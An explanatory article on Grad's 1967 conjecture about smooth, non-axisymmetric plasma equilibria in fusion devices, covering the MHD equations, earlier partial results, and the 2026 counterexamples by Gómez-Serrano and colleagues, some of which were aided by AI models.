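# Gemini 4 Argon and the 59-year-old conjecture about fusion plasmas

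## What was reported, and what does a reader need to know about fusion plasmas?

On 20 October 2026 the Greek technology site Techgear reported that Google's AI model Gemini 4 Argon had solved a 59-year-old problem in nuclear fusion within hours. The problem is Grad's conjecture. In 1967 the mathematician Harold Grad proposed that, apart from isolated cases, a plasma (a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons) can rest smoothly in a ring-shaped magnetic field only if the arrangement has a symmetry. Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor (2026) had already disproved the conjecture in September 2026, in *Counterexamples to Grad's Conjecture*, by proving that plasmas without any of the required symmetries can rest in this way. In *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry*, Issan, Citrin and colleagues (2026) later used Gemini to extend a set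 of counterexamples that physicists already had.

### Why a magnetic field, and why a ring

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei. The most promising reaction for a power plant joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into a helium nucleus and a fast neutron. A kilogram of this fuel yields over eight million times the energy of a kilogram of petrol. Nuclei repel one another electrically, and they fuse only when they come close enough for the nuclear force, which has a far shorter range, to bind them. This requires extremely hot fuel, up to ten times hotter than the centre of the sun according to *An Introduction to Stellarators* (Imbert-Gérard, Paul and Wright, 2019). A plasma at that temperature would damage any wall it touched, and the wall would cool the plasma.

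Stars hold their plasma together by gravity. On Earth, engineers can use magnetic fields instead, because the particles carry electric charge. In a straight, uniform magnetic field, a charged particle moves in a helix, circling tightly round a field line while travelling freely along it. In Wendelstein 7-X, a large German experiment, the ions' circles have a radius of about 2 millimetres, and the plasma measures about 50 centimetres from its centre to its edge. The field therefore keeps particles from moving far sideways but does not stop them from moving lengthwise.

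A straight magnetic bottle therefore leaks at both ends. *From tokamaks to stellarators* (Lazerson and Schmitt, 2017) explains that stronger fields at the ends reflect many of the particles, but the fastest still escape. The plasma then cools before it is hot enough to fuse. Most fusion researchers settled on bending the tube into a ring, or torus, so that it has no ends.

There is also a topological reason for the ring shape. Suppose the field lines stay on a closed surface and the field vanishes nowhere on it. That surface can't be a sphere, because of the "hairy ball" theorem, which says that the hair on a ball can't be combed flat without leaving a tuft or a bald spot somewhere. The hair on a torus can be combed flat everywhere.

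Bending the tube into a ring, however, makes the field uneven. The coils crowd together on the inner side of the ring, so the field is stronger there and weakens in proportion to 1/R, where R is the distance from the vertical axis through the hole. A particle circling in this field curves more tightly where the field is stronger, so its loops don't close and it drifts vertically. Ions drift one way and electrons the other. The separated charges create an electric field that pushes both outwards, towards the wall, so a magnetic field that runs only the long way round the ring cannot hold a plasma.

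Twisting the field lines solves this problem. If the lines also wind the short way round the ring, a particle following one of them spends part of its time in the upper half and part in the lower half. A particle that drifts downwards moves away from the centre of the plasma in the lower half and back towards it in the upper half, so the drift cancels out on average. Imbert-Gérard and colleagues compare this to honey on a dipper, which drips off unless someone keeps turning the dipper.

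### Thread on a ring

Such a field is roughly like a thread wound around a curtain ring. The thread passes through the hole, over the outside and through the hole again, moving a little farther along the ring with each turn until it has gone all the way round. The thread represents a field line, and the surface of the ring represents a flux surface, which field lines run along and never cross.

The rotational transform, written ι (the Greek letter iota), measures the twist as the number of turns a field line makes the short way round for each turn the long way. With ι = 2, a field line makes two turns the short way during one trip round the ring and then meets its own beginning. With ι = 3/2, it needs two trips and three short turns to close. If ι is irrational, like √2, the line never closes, and if followed far enough it passes arbitrarily close to every point of the surface. In *Analytic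 toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*, the physicist Landreman (2026) used another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, to find two families of solutions. In one of them, every field line has ι = 2.

A plasma has many flux surfaces, one inside another, like the layers of a cable bent into a loop. At the centre they shrink to a single closed curve, the magnetic axis. Each surface has one value of ι, and if ι changes from one surface to the next, physicists call the change shear. A surface where ι is a ratio of two whole numbers is called a rational surface, and every field line on it closes on itself. Rational surfaces are important in the history of Grad's conjecture because an equilibrium must meet an extra requirement on them, the Hamada condition, to keep the electric currents there finite.

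### Tokamaks and stellarators

The two leading designs produce the twist in different ways. In a tokamak, a large electric current flows through the plasma the long way round, and the current's magnetic field supplies the short-way component. A tokamak is nearly axisymmetric, meaning that it looks almost the same after a rotation by any angle about its vertical axis. A stellarator gets its twist from the shape of the magnetic field that its external coils produce, which means it can't be axisymmetric.

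Lazerson and Schmitt put both ways into one formula:

ι = μ₀I / (S₁₁Φ′) − S₁₂ / S₁₁

Here I is the current that flows the long way round inside a flux surface, μ₀ is a physical constant, and Φ′ is the rate at which the magnetic flux through the cross-section grows from one surface to the next. S₁₁ and S₁₂ depend on the geometry of the surfaces. In an axisymmetric device S₁₂ is zero, so there is no twist without a current. Without that symmetry, the second term gives a twist even when I is zero.

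Two kinds of shape can produce this twist. The magnetic axis can leave the plane, as it did in the first stellarator, which Lyman Spitzer shaped like a figure eight. Or the cross-section can be an ellipse that rotates along the ring. Most stellarators combine the two. Lazerson and Schmitt tested the effect of shape numerically by deforming the boundary of an axisymmetric ring with no current. A rotating ellipse produced twist all the way in to the axis, while a rotating triangular deformation changed the twist at the edge but not in the core.

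A tokamak's flat coils are comparatively easy to build, but the design relies on a current in the plasma. A transformer usually drives this current by changing the current in a central coil. That change cannot go on indefinitely, so the method does not allow continuous operation. The plasma current also feeds instabilities, some of which end in a disruption, a sudden loss of the whole plasma. A stellarator needs no driven current, so it can run steadily and tends to suffer less from these instabilities, but its coils have complicated three-dimensional shapes.

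Another difference, more important for Grad's conjecture, is that a stellarator is not guaranteed to have nested flux surfaces. In exact axisymmetry, a current in the plasma guarantees that the surfaces exist and lie inside one another, and a conservation law keeps the particles close to them. In a stellarator, the field lines may instead form islands, in which a separate bundle of small tori winds around its own axis, or they may wander chaotically through a volume without lying on any surface. Heat travels fast along field lines, so the temperature evens out across an island or a chaotic region, and the plasma insulates poorly there. Whether a perfect set of nested surfaces can exist without axisymmetry is therefore a basic question for stellarators.

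### The equations of balance

To ask that question precisely, one needs a model of the plasma. The usual one is magnetohydrodynamics (MHD), which ignores individual particles and treats the plasma as a single electrically conducting fluid. An equilibrium is a state in which all the forces on this fluid cancel, so that it can stay at rest. Two equations define it:

(∇×B)×B = ∇p

∇·B = 0

B is the magnetic field, which has a strength and a direction at every point in space, and p is the pressure. The curl of B, written ∇×B, measures how the field circulates around a point. By Ampère's law, it equals the density of electric current, in units where μ₀ is 1. A magnetic field exerts a force on a current, at right angles to both, and the left side of the first equation is this force. On the right side, ∇p points in the direction where pressure rises fastest. The plasma pushes the opposite way, from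 high pressure to low. So when the first equation holds, the inward magnetic force exactly balances the outward push of the plasma at every point.

The second equation means that a magnetic field has no sources, so as much of it enters any region as leaves it. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues also require the field to run along the plasma's outer surface, not through it.

One consequence takes a single line. Multiply both sides of the first equation by B, using the dot product:

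B·∇p = B·[(∇×B)×B] = 0

The right side is zero because a cross product is perpendicular to both of its factors, and B is one of them. So B·∇p, which describes how the pressure changes along a field line, is also zero. The pressure is therefore constant along each field line, and the line stays on the constant-pressure surface where it starts. In a well-behaved fusion plasma, these surfaces are the nested tori, and the pressure is highest on the magnetic axis and falls from one surface to the next towards the edge.

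Conversely, if a chaotic field line passes arbitrarily close to every point of a region, the pressure must be constant throughout that region, so the region cannot confine plasma. A plasma needs magnetic surfaces to maintain a hot, dense core and a cool edge.

None of this proves that solutions exist. With axisymmetry, the problem reduces to a single two-dimensional equation, the Grad–Shafranov equation, named partly after the same Harold Grad. Physicists have known explicit solutions to it since the 1960s. Without axisymmetry, this reduction fails, and one has to find a three-dimensional field that balances the pressure everywhere and whose lines also lie on tori. It is hard to satisfy both conditions at once.

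A number called beta tells how much plasma a given field holds. It is the pressure of the plasma divided by the pressure of the magnetic field. That a field has a pressure at all follows from rewriting the magnetic force:

(∇×B)×B = (B·∇)B − ∇(|B|²/2)

The last term has the same form as the force from an ordinary pressure of size |B|²/2. The other term acts like tension in a stretched string and pulls curved field lines straight. In Landreman's worked example for his ι = 2 family, where the plasma pressure falls to zero at the boundary, beta averages 2/57 over the volume, or about 3.5 per cent.

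### Symmetries that a stellarator keeps

Stellarators are not axisymmetric, but most consist of identical segments called field periods. Wendelstein 7-X has five, so a rotation by a fifth of a full turn leaves its field unchanged, and its builders could use the same coil shapes five times. Landreman's solutions have two field periods.

Nearly all stellarators so far also have a property called stellarator symmetry. With the ring lying flat and a suitable horizontal line through its centre as the x-axis, a half-turn about that line moves each point (x, y, z) to (x, −y, −z). This half-turn maps the flux surfaces onto themselves. It also maps the magnetic field onto itself, but with the direction reversed, so the field at the new point has the same y and z components as at the old one and an x component of opposite sign. The symmetry is useful in computing because one half of the field determines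 the other.

Both properties are weaker than axisymmetry, which requires the field to stay the same under rotation by any angle. Neither is one of the symmetries Grad allowed as exceptions, so an equilibrium with both can still refute the conjecture, as Landreman's do. The solutions that Issan and colleagues obtained with Gemini also have two field periods but lack stellarator symmetry.

### Balance is not stability

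A pencil standing on its point is in equilibrium because the forces on it cancel, but the slightest touch makes it fall. Similarly, a plasma may satisfy the equations above exactly and still move away from equilibrium after the slightest disturbance. Physicists need a separate calculation to check for this, in which they displace the plasma a little and see whether the forces push it back or carry it further. Grad's conjecture is only about equilibrium, so a counterexample proves that a balanced state exists but leaves open whether a real plasma would remain in it.

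An equilibrium also doesn't guarantee that individual particles stay inside, because MHD averages over them. Particles that keep circulating around the ring stay close to the flux surfaces, if those surfaces exist. Others bounce back and forth where the field is weak, and in a stellarator these trapped particles can drift out unless the field has some further property. One such property, which designers often aim for, is quasisymmetry, in which the field's strength has a symmetry although its direction has none.

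### The same equations in a fluid

The people who refuted the conjecture are mathematicians, and much of the earlier work came from mathematicians who study fluids. The reason is a coincidence of form. A fluid without friction and of constant density, in steady flow with velocity u and pressure P, obeys

(∇×u)×u = −∇(P/ρ₀ + |u|²/2)

∇·u = 0

where ρ₀ is the density. These are the steady Euler equations. Write B in place of u, and p in place of minus the quantity in brackets, and they turn into the equations of plasma equilibrium. Streamlines take the part of field lines, and the local spin of the fluid takes the part of the electric current. Even the one-line result above has a familiar counterpart: it becomes Bernoulli's principle, by which the quantity in brackets stays constant along a streamline. Every plasma equilibrium in a ring is therefore also a steady flow of an ideal fluid round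 the inside of that ring, and whoever finds one has found the other.

The match holds only for steady states. When they change over time, a magnetised plasma and an ordinary fluid follow different laws, so a proof that one is stable doesn't show that the other is. But the question of whether steady states exist is the same mathematical problem for both. In April 2020, Constantin, Drivas and Ginsberg presented their work on these equations, *Construction of approximate quasisymmetric equilibria sustained by a small force*, at Princeton. They stated Grad's conjecture in mathematical form and noted that it was still open.

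## What did Harold Grad conjecture in 1967, and why was it believed?

Harold Grad published his doubts in January 1967 in the *Physics of Fluids* paper *Toroidal Containment of a Plasma*. He wrote that holding a plasma in a ring is much more complicated than holding it in an open-ended mirror machine. The flux surfaces might not exist, the particles might drift out, and there might be no self-consistent equilibrium.

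Studies of stability usually assume an equilibrium and then disturb it. Grad objected that there could be "a more primitive reason than instability" for a plasma to escape, namely that no suitable equilibrium exists. Constantin, Drivas and Ginsberg quote this remark in *Flexibility and rigidity in steady fluid motion* (2020) to explain why the existence of equilibria matters for fusion.

Grad first stated the conjecture cautiously. In the passage Landreman quotes from the 1967 paper, he called it "very unlikely" that there was "a general class of toroidal equilibria with smooth p". By 1985 he was firmer, writing that apart from the symmetric exceptions "there are no families of solutions depending smoothly on a parameter", and that no further exceptions had turned up since 1967.

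Grad counted four exceptions. A plasma may be two-dimensional, meaning that nothing changes along one straight direction. It may have axial symmetry, like an ideal tokamak, or helical symmetry, which means that turning it about an axis while sliding it along that axis leaves it unchanged. Or it may be its own mirror image in a plane.

Grad's conjecture concerned families of equilibria, meaning sets that change gradually with a parameter such as the pressure or the shape of the boundary. A fusion device needs such a family because its plasma heats up from a low pressure and its coils are never perfectly accurate. Grad left open the possibility that isolated asymmetric equilibria exist, but one of these would be of little use to an engineer.

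### The modern statement

Grad never wrote his conjecture as a theorem with hypotheses, but Constantin and colleagues did in 2020. They consider a smooth equilibrium, with no outside force, in a region shaped like a ring or a cylinder. The field may vanish only on the magnetic axis, and nested surfaces of constant pressure must fill the region. In their version of the conjecture, any such equilibrium that is not isolated has plane-reflection, axial or helical symmetry.

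An equilibrium is isolated if it has no near neighbours except trivial copies of itself, made by rescaling or shifting it. Constantin and colleagues thought it possible that no isolated equilibrium exists. Enciso, Kepplinger and Peralta-Salas later found isolated steady fluid flows in certain closed three-dimensional spaces other than ordinary space. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues remark that this suggests the proviso about isolated equilibria does exclude some equilibria.

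Helical symmetry is possible only in an endless straight tube, because a ring cannot slide along an axis and still cover itself. Mirror symmetry is possible in a ring, but it forces every field line of a plasma with nested pressure surfaces to close on itself. In the mirror-symmetric rings that Lortz constructed in 1970, the lines also have no twist, which makes the rings useless for confinement. The conjecture therefore left only axisymmetry for a smooth plasma that could work in a reactor, which meant that stellarators, unlike tokamaks, could not have perfect equilibria.

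Mathematicians have used different versions of the conjecture. In their slides of April 2020, Constantin and colleagues listed only axial and helical symmetry, and they added plane reflection in the paper a few months later. *Asymmetry of MHD equilibria for generic adapted metrics* (Cardona, Duignan and Perrella, 2023) uses a stricter version for solid tori, in which any equilibrium whose pressure surfaces are nested tori must be axisymmetric. This version makes no exception for mirror-symmetric or isolated equilibria, so a single smooth example without axisymmetry would refute it.

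### The argument from rational surfaces

Grad's reasoning starts from the electric current. Write J for the current density ∇×B. The force balance J×B = ∇p determines only the part of the current that crosses the field lines:

J⊥ = (B×∇p)/|B|²

The rest of the current runs along the field, so the whole current is J = J⊥ + λB, with a number λ that may differ from point to point. Current cannot pile up anywhere, because the divergence of a curl is always zero. This gives an equation for λ:

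B·∇λ = −∇·J⊥

The left side measures how λ changes as one moves along a field line, and the right side is already fixed by the pressure and the field. If the line closes on itself, λ must come back to its starting value after one circuit, so all the changes along the way must add up to zero. Working out the sum shows that this happens in two cases. Either the pressure gradient is zero on that surface, or the integral

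T = ∮ dℓ/|B|

has the same value for every field line on the surface. The second case is the Hamada condition. T is the time a point would need for one circuit if it moved along the line with speed |B|. In the fluid version of the problem, it is simply the time that a drop of fluid takes to return to where it started.

If neither holds, the current becomes infinite. To see how, break λ up into wave patterns that repeat m times the short way round the torus and n times the long way. In suitable coordinates, each pattern has a strength

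λₘₙ ∝ p′ hₘₙ / (mι − n)

where p′ is the pressure gradient and hₘₙ measures how strongly the unevenness of the field contains that pattern. On the surface where ι = n/m, the denominator is zero. Take m = 2 and n = 3, which belong to ι = 3/2. On a nearby surface with ι = 1.501, the denominator is 0.002, so division by it multiplies the current pattern by 500, and the factor grows without limit as ι approaches 3/2. A smooth plasma needs p′ or hₘₙ to vanish there.

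A plasma with shear has infinitely many rational surfaces. If ι rises from 1.5 at the axis to 1.6 at the edge, it must equal 17/11, 14/9 and 11/7 somewhere in between, and there is always another fraction between any two. Rational surfaces therefore lie arbitrarily close to every surface in the plasma, and the plasma has to meet the Hamada condition on every rational surface.

If the condition fails on every rational surface, the pressure gradient is zero on all of them. These surfaces lie arbitrarily close to every point, and in a smooth plasma the gradient varies continuously, so it must be zero everywhere. The pressure would then be the same throughout, and the field would confine nothing.

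If the pressure doesn't have to be smooth, it can be flat near the fractions and fall elsewhere. *Fractal Pressure Profiles and Equilibria in Cylindrically-Symmetric Ideal MHD* constructs such a profile by setting the gradient to 0 wherever t lies within d/mᵏ of a fraction n/m, and to −1 everywhere else. With k = 3 and d = 0.1, for example, the flat stretches cover at most about 27 per cent of the range from 0 to 1, so the pressure still drops. But the places where it drops contain no unbroken interval, however short. The current stays finite and jumps from value to value.

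### Where the argument is not a proof

The weak point in the argument is the assumption that a plasma without symmetry must fail the Hamada condition. This looks plausible because the field must meet a requirement on each of infinitely many surfaces, and there is no obvious reason for an irregular field to meet them all. But a three-dimensional field also has infinitely many adjustable details, and nobody had shown that every choice of them fails. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues cautiously write that the condition "appears to force the pressure to flatten".

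The argument also relies on shear. If ι is the same on every surface, it doesn't pass through any fractions between the axis and the edge. If every line also closes, the plasma only has to satisfy a simpler rule, that lines at equal pressure have equal T. Drivas, Elgindi and Ginsberg (2025) report in *On the existence of fibered three-dimensional perfect fluid equilibria* that Grad's writings, some of them with Hanan Rubin, show he understood that equilibria with only closed field lines could exist without symmetry. His objection concerned lines that never close but cover a whole surface, because then there is no simple way to solve equations like the one for λ by following a line round.

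Some theorems supported Grad's conjecture. Palumbo proved that if the field strength is constant on each flux surface, the equilibrium must be axisymmetric. This result covers only a narrow class of equilibria, though, since most stellarator fields vary in strength over a surface.

Cardona and colleagues found a different sort of evidence. They kept the magnetic field and pressure of an equilibrium but changed the rule for measuring distances in space, in ways that still satisfied the equations of force balance. For almost every such rule, the equilibrium had no continuous symmetry, so the conjecture fails in these distorted spaces. Their result does not settle the question for ordinary space, but it shows that nested surfaces and force balance do not by themselves require a symmetry. If Grad was right, the reason had to lie in the special geometry of ordinary space.

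### Why axisymmetric plasmas are exempt

In an axisymmetric plasma with twist, every closed field line on a rational surface is a rotated copy of every other. They all have the same length and pass through the same field strengths, so T is the same for all of them and the Hamada condition holds automatically.

The symmetry also leads to the Grad–Shafranov equation. Let R be the distance from the vertical axis, Z the height and φ the angle the long way round. One can then build the whole field from a function ψ(R, Z) that is constant on each flux surface:

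B = F(ψ)∇φ + ∇φ×∇ψ

The first term is the part of the field that runs the long way, with strength F/R, and the second supplies the short-way part. Any field of this form has zero divergence, and its lines stay on the surfaces of constant ψ. Force balance then leaves one condition on ψ:

∂²ψ/∂R² − (1/R) ∂ψ/∂R + ∂²ψ/∂Z² = −R² p′(ψ) − F(ψ)F′(ψ)

A physicist can choose the functions p and F and then solve for ψ in a flat cross-section of the ring. The equation is elliptic, a type that also describes stretched membranes. Elliptic equations have a mature theory and impose no special conditions on rational surfaces. Hicks derived the same equation for fluids in 1898, long before fusion research began.

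In 1968 Solov'ev found a solution that plasma physicists still use. Kaltsas, Kuiroukidis and Throumoulopoulos (2026), in *Construction of three-dimensional equilibria of a magnetically confined plasma*, write it in units where the magnetic axis has radius 1. They take the pressure and F² to be linear in ψ:

p = pₐ − 2(1 + δ²)ψ and F² = F₀² + 4εψ

Then p′ = −2(1 + δ²) and FF′ = 2ε are both constants, and the right side of the Grad–Shafranov equation becomes 2(1 + δ²)R² − 2ε. The solution is

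ψ = Z²(R² − ε) + (δ²/4)(R² − 1)²

This ψ satisfies the equation because its first term contributes 2(R² − ε) to the left side and its second contributes 2δ²R², which add up to the right side. At R = 1 and Z = 0, ψ is zero and the pressure is highest, at pₐ. Around that point the curves of constant ψ are nested ovals, and rotating them about the vertical axis gives nested tori. The number δ mainly controls how tall the ovals are, and ε controls how compact the ring is.

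Helical plasmas in an endless straight tube have a similar two-dimensional equation of their own.

### What each partial result gave up

Over more than fifty years, mathematicians and physicists constructed many equilibria with less symmetry than a tokamak, but each lacked a property that the conjecture or a fusion device requires.

The rings Lortz constructed in 1970 are smooth and have varying pressure. His method builds on an idea of Grad and Rubin. He started from a current-free field with a mirror plane, in which every line closes, and computed T for each line. He then made the pressure a function of T so that lines with equal pressure have equal T, as the Hamada condition requires. That pressure requires a certain current, the current changes the field, and the new field has slightly different values of T, so he repeated the calculation. If the pressure is small enough, the repetitions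 converge to an exact equilibrium. The mirror plane is essential because it makes the lines close at every stage.

One drawback of Lortz's solution is that its rotational transform is zero. Drivas and colleagues also point out that Lortz had no control over how T varies from line to line, so the surfaces of constant pressure may not be nested. There could be islands, or whole regions where the pressure is flat.

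Another approach is to allow solutions that are not smooth. In 1996 Bruno and Laurence proved that equilibria exist in slightly deformed axisymmetric rings if the pressure changes in steps. Between the steps the pressure is constant, and the current runs along the field and exerts no force. At each step a sheet of current separates two layers, and p + |B|²/2 is the same on both sides. The steps sit only on surfaces where ι is irrational and far enough from simple fractions, so the pressure gradient is zero on every rational surface and Grad's difficulty does not arise.

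In *MHD equilibria with nonconstant pressure in nondegenerate toroidal domains* (2021), Enciso, Luque and Peralta-Salas extended this to rings that are far from axisymmetric and may even be knotted. They begin with a force-free field in a thin inner torus, continue it outwards as a different force-free field that balances the chosen pressure jump, find a suitable irrational surface farther out, and repeat the process any number of times. The results are true equilibria in a generalised sense, but the field jumps at each sheet. Grad had asked about smooth equilibria, and Enciso and colleagues wrote that his conjecture "remains wide open".

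In the 1990s, Kaiser and Salat wrote down explicit equilibria that were smooth and exactly balanced, but surrounded an infinitely long straight axis instead of forming a ring. The field lines are closed curves in planes perpendicular to the axis, and the pressure surfaces have elliptical cross-sections whose proportions and orientation can change freely along it. The equilibria have no mirror, axial or helical symmetry. An infinitely long plasma is no use for confinement, and it was unclear whether one could bend it into a ring without spoiling the balance. In 2026, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues did so, refuting the conjecture.

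Constantin, Drivas and Ginsberg (2020), in *On quasisymmetric plasma equilibria sustained by small force*, gave up exact balance. Their plasmas are smooth rings with nested surfaces and no symmetry, but they obey

J×B = ∇p + f

with a small extra force f that nothing in the plasma supplies. To find them, they chose a direction close to that of ordinary rotation and changed the rule for measuring distance so that this direction became a true symmetry. In the altered space they could solve a version of the Grad–Shafranov equation. Back in ordinary space the solution no longer balances exactly, and f makes up the difference. The closer the chosen direction is to a real rotation, the smaller f can be, but it disappears only when the symmetry is exact.

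Drivas and colleagues came nearest in October 2025. They adapted Lortz's method to a periodic cylinder, a straight tube whose ends are treated as joined. The tube's wall has m identical ridges around it, and the magnetic field lines circle the tube the short way and close on themselves. Lortz needed a small pressure for his iteration to converge. Drivas and colleagues used a large m instead, so the pressure can be high, and they could prove that the surfaces of constant pressure are nested. They could also choose the shape of the outer wall within certain symmetries, which gives infinitely many neighbouring solutions and answers the worry that such examples are isolated.

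Their tube still has a mirror plane, so it is consistent with the 2020 wording of the conjecture. Drivas and colleagues did not think this remaining symmetry was essential and expected solutions without any symmetry to exist nearby. They also suggested restricting the conjecture to fields whose lines cover nearly every surface densely, because Grad's objection was really about those fields.

### A disputed claim

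The physicists Sorokina and Ilgisonis (2024) had already announced a refutation in *Existence of true plasma equilibria in asymmetric magnetic fields*. They said they had the first explicit counterexamples, a family of smooth solutions with nested surfaces and continuous profiles of pressure and ι. They generalised the Grad–Shafranov equation to fields without axisymmetry and added a weak, wavy disturbance to a known symmetric solution.

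Other researchers disagree about what this achieved. Kaltsas and colleagues accept the solutions as concrete counterexamples, though only weakly asymmetric ones. Landreman lists the work among approximate methods, which keep only the first-order effect of a small departure from axisymmetry. If Landreman is right, the forces balance nearly, but not exactly, and the example doesn't decide the conjecture, because there may be no exact solution close to the approximate one. Drivas and colleagues, writing ten months after the paper appeared, did not include it in their list of known exceptions.

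In March 2026, Kaltsas and colleagues constructed strongly asymmetric rings in which the plasma's pressure along the magnetic field differs from its pressure across it. They set the pressure along the field to P₀ + |B|²/2 and the pressure across it to P₀ − |B|²/2, with P₀ constant. With this choice the forces balance for any magnetic field, so they only had to find a field with good surfaces. They looked for the surfaces by following field lines on a computer for 400 trips round the ring. Grad's conjecture is about plasmas with the same pressure in all directions, so these examples do not refute it.

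### Stellarators came first

The conjecture is a claim in mathematical physics about exact, smooth solutions of idealised equations, and fusion researchers built machines without knowing whether it was true. Spitzer had built his figure-eight stellarator before Grad wrote his paper, and engineers designed and built Wendelstein 7-X while the question was open. A real machine can work with surfaces that are only nearly perfect. Designers computed their equilibria numerically, often with programs that assume nested surfaces.

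They lacked a guarantee that the computed plasmas approximate something that exists. Mathematicians had such a guarantee in two dimensions. Constantin, Drivas and Ginsberg proved in *Flexibility and rigidity of free boundary MHD equilibria* that, under mild conditions, a two-dimensional plasma at rest with no external currents must be a circular disc, but that suitable currents around it can hold it in other shapes. They wrote that a similar result in three dimensions "would provide theoretical justification for the Stellarator program".

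## Who first refuted the conjecture?

Javier Gómez-Serrano, Lukas Liehr and Mitchell Taylor refuted Grad's conjecture in September 2026. Their counterexamples are smooth plasma rings with nested pressure surfaces. Each ring consists of N identical segments, and its only symmetries are the N rotations that map the segments onto one another. Landreman, whose own solutions appeared in the same month, credits the three with falsifying the conjecture.

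Each earlier candidate had failed to meet a condition. Researchers dispute whether the forces balance exactly in the solutions of Sorokina and Ilgisonis. *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type* (2026) mentions another early construction, by the same mathematicians, in rings that can be knotted, but its magnetic field is only Hölder continuous. Such a field has no breaks but can be too rough to have derivatives, in which case the current density ∇×B is not defined in the ordinary sense.

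### The theorem, clause by clause

The theorem describes a collection of rings that differ in the number of segments, N, and in a number λ, which affects the shape of each segment and comes from a short interval between 0 and 1/2. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues proved that for any segment length there is a threshold N₀ such that every N from N₀ upwards and every λ in the interval give an equilibrium.

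The table compares these equilibria with the conjecture as Constantin and colleagues worded it in 2020. *An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group* (2026) uses the same wording.

| Clause of the conjecture | Property of the counterexamples |
|---|---|
| The equilibrium is smooth | Field and pressure have derivatives of every order, right up to the outer surface |
| No outside force acts | The magnetic force balances the pressure gradient exactly at every point |
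| The region is a ring or a cylinder | The region is a solid torus that nowhere runs into itself |
| Nested pressure surfaces fill the region | Every surface of constant pressure is a torus, except the innermost, which is a round circle, the magnetic axis |
| The field vanishes at most on the magnetic axis | The field is zero on that circle and nowhere else |
| The equilibrium is not isolated | A continuous range of λ gives equilibria that are not copies of one another |
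| It must then have plane-reflection, axial or helical symmetry | It has only the N rotations |

Symmetry under the N rotations is not axial symmetry. If N is 100, turning the ring by 3.6 degrees leaves it unchanged, but turning it by 1.8 degrees does not.

Gómez-Serrano and colleagues also tested motions that reverse the direction of the field everywhere, and found no further symmetry. This rules out stellarator symmetry, which combines a half-turn with this reversal. Their rings are therefore less symmetric than nearly all stellarators engineers have designed.

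### A straight plasma made of ellipses

The proof starts from a plasma with a straight axis, of the kind that Kaiser and Salat had found in the 1990s. Its field lines are ellipses in planes perpendicular to the axis. In one such plane, let x and z be the distances from the centre along the two axes of the ellipses. A number r between 0 and 1 picks out one ellipse, and an angle θ marks a position on it:

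x = a r cos θ, z = b r sin θ

The magnetic field at that point is

B = (−a r sin θ, b r cos θ)

This is the velocity of a point that runs along the ellipse while θ grows at a steady rate of 1. The acceleration of the moving point is (B·∇)B, and it equals −(x, z), which points straight at the centre. Adding up the squares also gives

x² + z² + |B|² = (a² + b²) r²

Now choose a and b so that a² + b² = 2. The formula for the magnetic force from the first section then becomes

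(∇×B)×B = (B·∇)B − ∇(|B|²/2) = −∇(x² + z² + |B|²)/2 = −∇(r²)

So a pressure p = pₐ − r², highest on the axis, balances the magnetic force exactly. The calculation doesn't depend on which way the ellipse points, so the balance still holds if the tilt changes from one plane to the next along the axis, provided that a² + b² stays equal to 2.

Gómez-Serrano and colleagues took a = √(1+ρ) and b = √(1−ρ), with a small fixed number ρ, and let the tilt vary along each segment as

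α(ζ) = α₀ + δ(cos ζ + λ sin 2ζ)

Here ζ runs from 0 to 2π over one segment, or cell. The ellipses swing back and forth around an average tilt α₀, and the small number δ sets how far they swing.

They designed this formula so that the ring's only symmetry would be rotation by whole cells. Turning the ring upside down changes the average tilt from α₀ to −α₀, which is a different orientation of the ellipse because they chose an α₀ that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees. The term cos ζ repeats only after a complete cell, so rotating the ring by part of a cell isn't a symmetry. The term sin 2ζ changes sign when the direction along the axis is reversed, so reversing the ring isn't a symmetry either.

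The same formula shows why the equilibria are not isolated. Moving, reflecting or enlarging a plasma, strengthening its field, or adding a constant to its pressure produces only a trivial copy. For a given N, all the magnetic axes are circles of the same size, which rules out enlarging, and none of the other operations can turn the tilt pattern for one value of λ into the pattern for another. Each plasma in the interior of the range therefore has others arbitrarily close to it that are not trivial copies.

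These arguments have to hold for the finished ring as well as the straight plasma, and bending the plasma changes the solution slightly. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues therefore chose coordinates that keep the tilt on the magnetic axis exactly as the formula prescribes. They calculate the tilt from the second derivatives of the pressure on the axis, which determine the shape and orientation of the innermost pressure surfaces.

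The choice of field also satisfies the Hamada condition, which had been the main reason to believe Grad's conjecture. A point moving along any of these field lines with speed |B| returns after a time of 2π, because θ grows at rate 1. The integral of dℓ/|B| is therefore the same for every line. The field in the finished ring follows the same rule, so the condition holds there too.

### Why bending spoils the solution

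Making a ring requires bending the straight cells. The amount of bending, ε, is the fraction of a full circle that one cell turns through. Bending compresses the cell's material on the inner side of the curve and stretches it on the outer side.

If one simply bends the straight solution, the equations for the forces still hold, but the magnetic field no longer has zero divergence, so it would need sources and sinks. This error is proportional to ε, so it is small when each cell bends a little. The rest of the proof removes it by slightly changing the shape of the plasma.

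Newton's method is a familiar way to remove a small error. To find the square root of 2, for example, we can start from 1.5, replace the equation x² = 2 with its best linear approximation there, and solve that simpler equation. This gives 1.41667, and a second step gives 1.414216, which is correct to five decimal places. For the plasma, the unknown is a function that gives the position of every point in the cell, but each step still involves solving a linear equation for the correction.

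### Solving the linear equation

Most of the paper deals with this linear equation. One difficulty is that it has too many solutions, because relabelling the points of a cell changes the formulas without changing the plasma. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues add conditions that pick out one labelling.

They then split the correction into waves along the cell, with n waves per cell, and treat rapid and slow waves differently. For the rapid waves, they divide the cross-section into a small disc around the axis, whose radius shrinks like 1/n, and the region outside it. Inside the disc, they start from the explicit solution for circular cross-sections, which uses Bessel functions, the functions that also describe a vibrating drum. Outside the disc, they solve part of the equations by starting at its edge and working outwards. Errors can grow along the way, and grow faster for larger n, so they measure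 every function with a weight that decreases outwards at a matching rate. Other parts of the equations behave like those of a stretched membrane. They solve these in both regions and match the results at the border.

Only finitely many slow waves remain. For these, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues compare the equation with a simpler case they can solve directly, in which all the ellipses have the same shape and tilt. Finally, they combine the results for rapid and slow waves and show that the coupling between them is too weak to spoil the solution.

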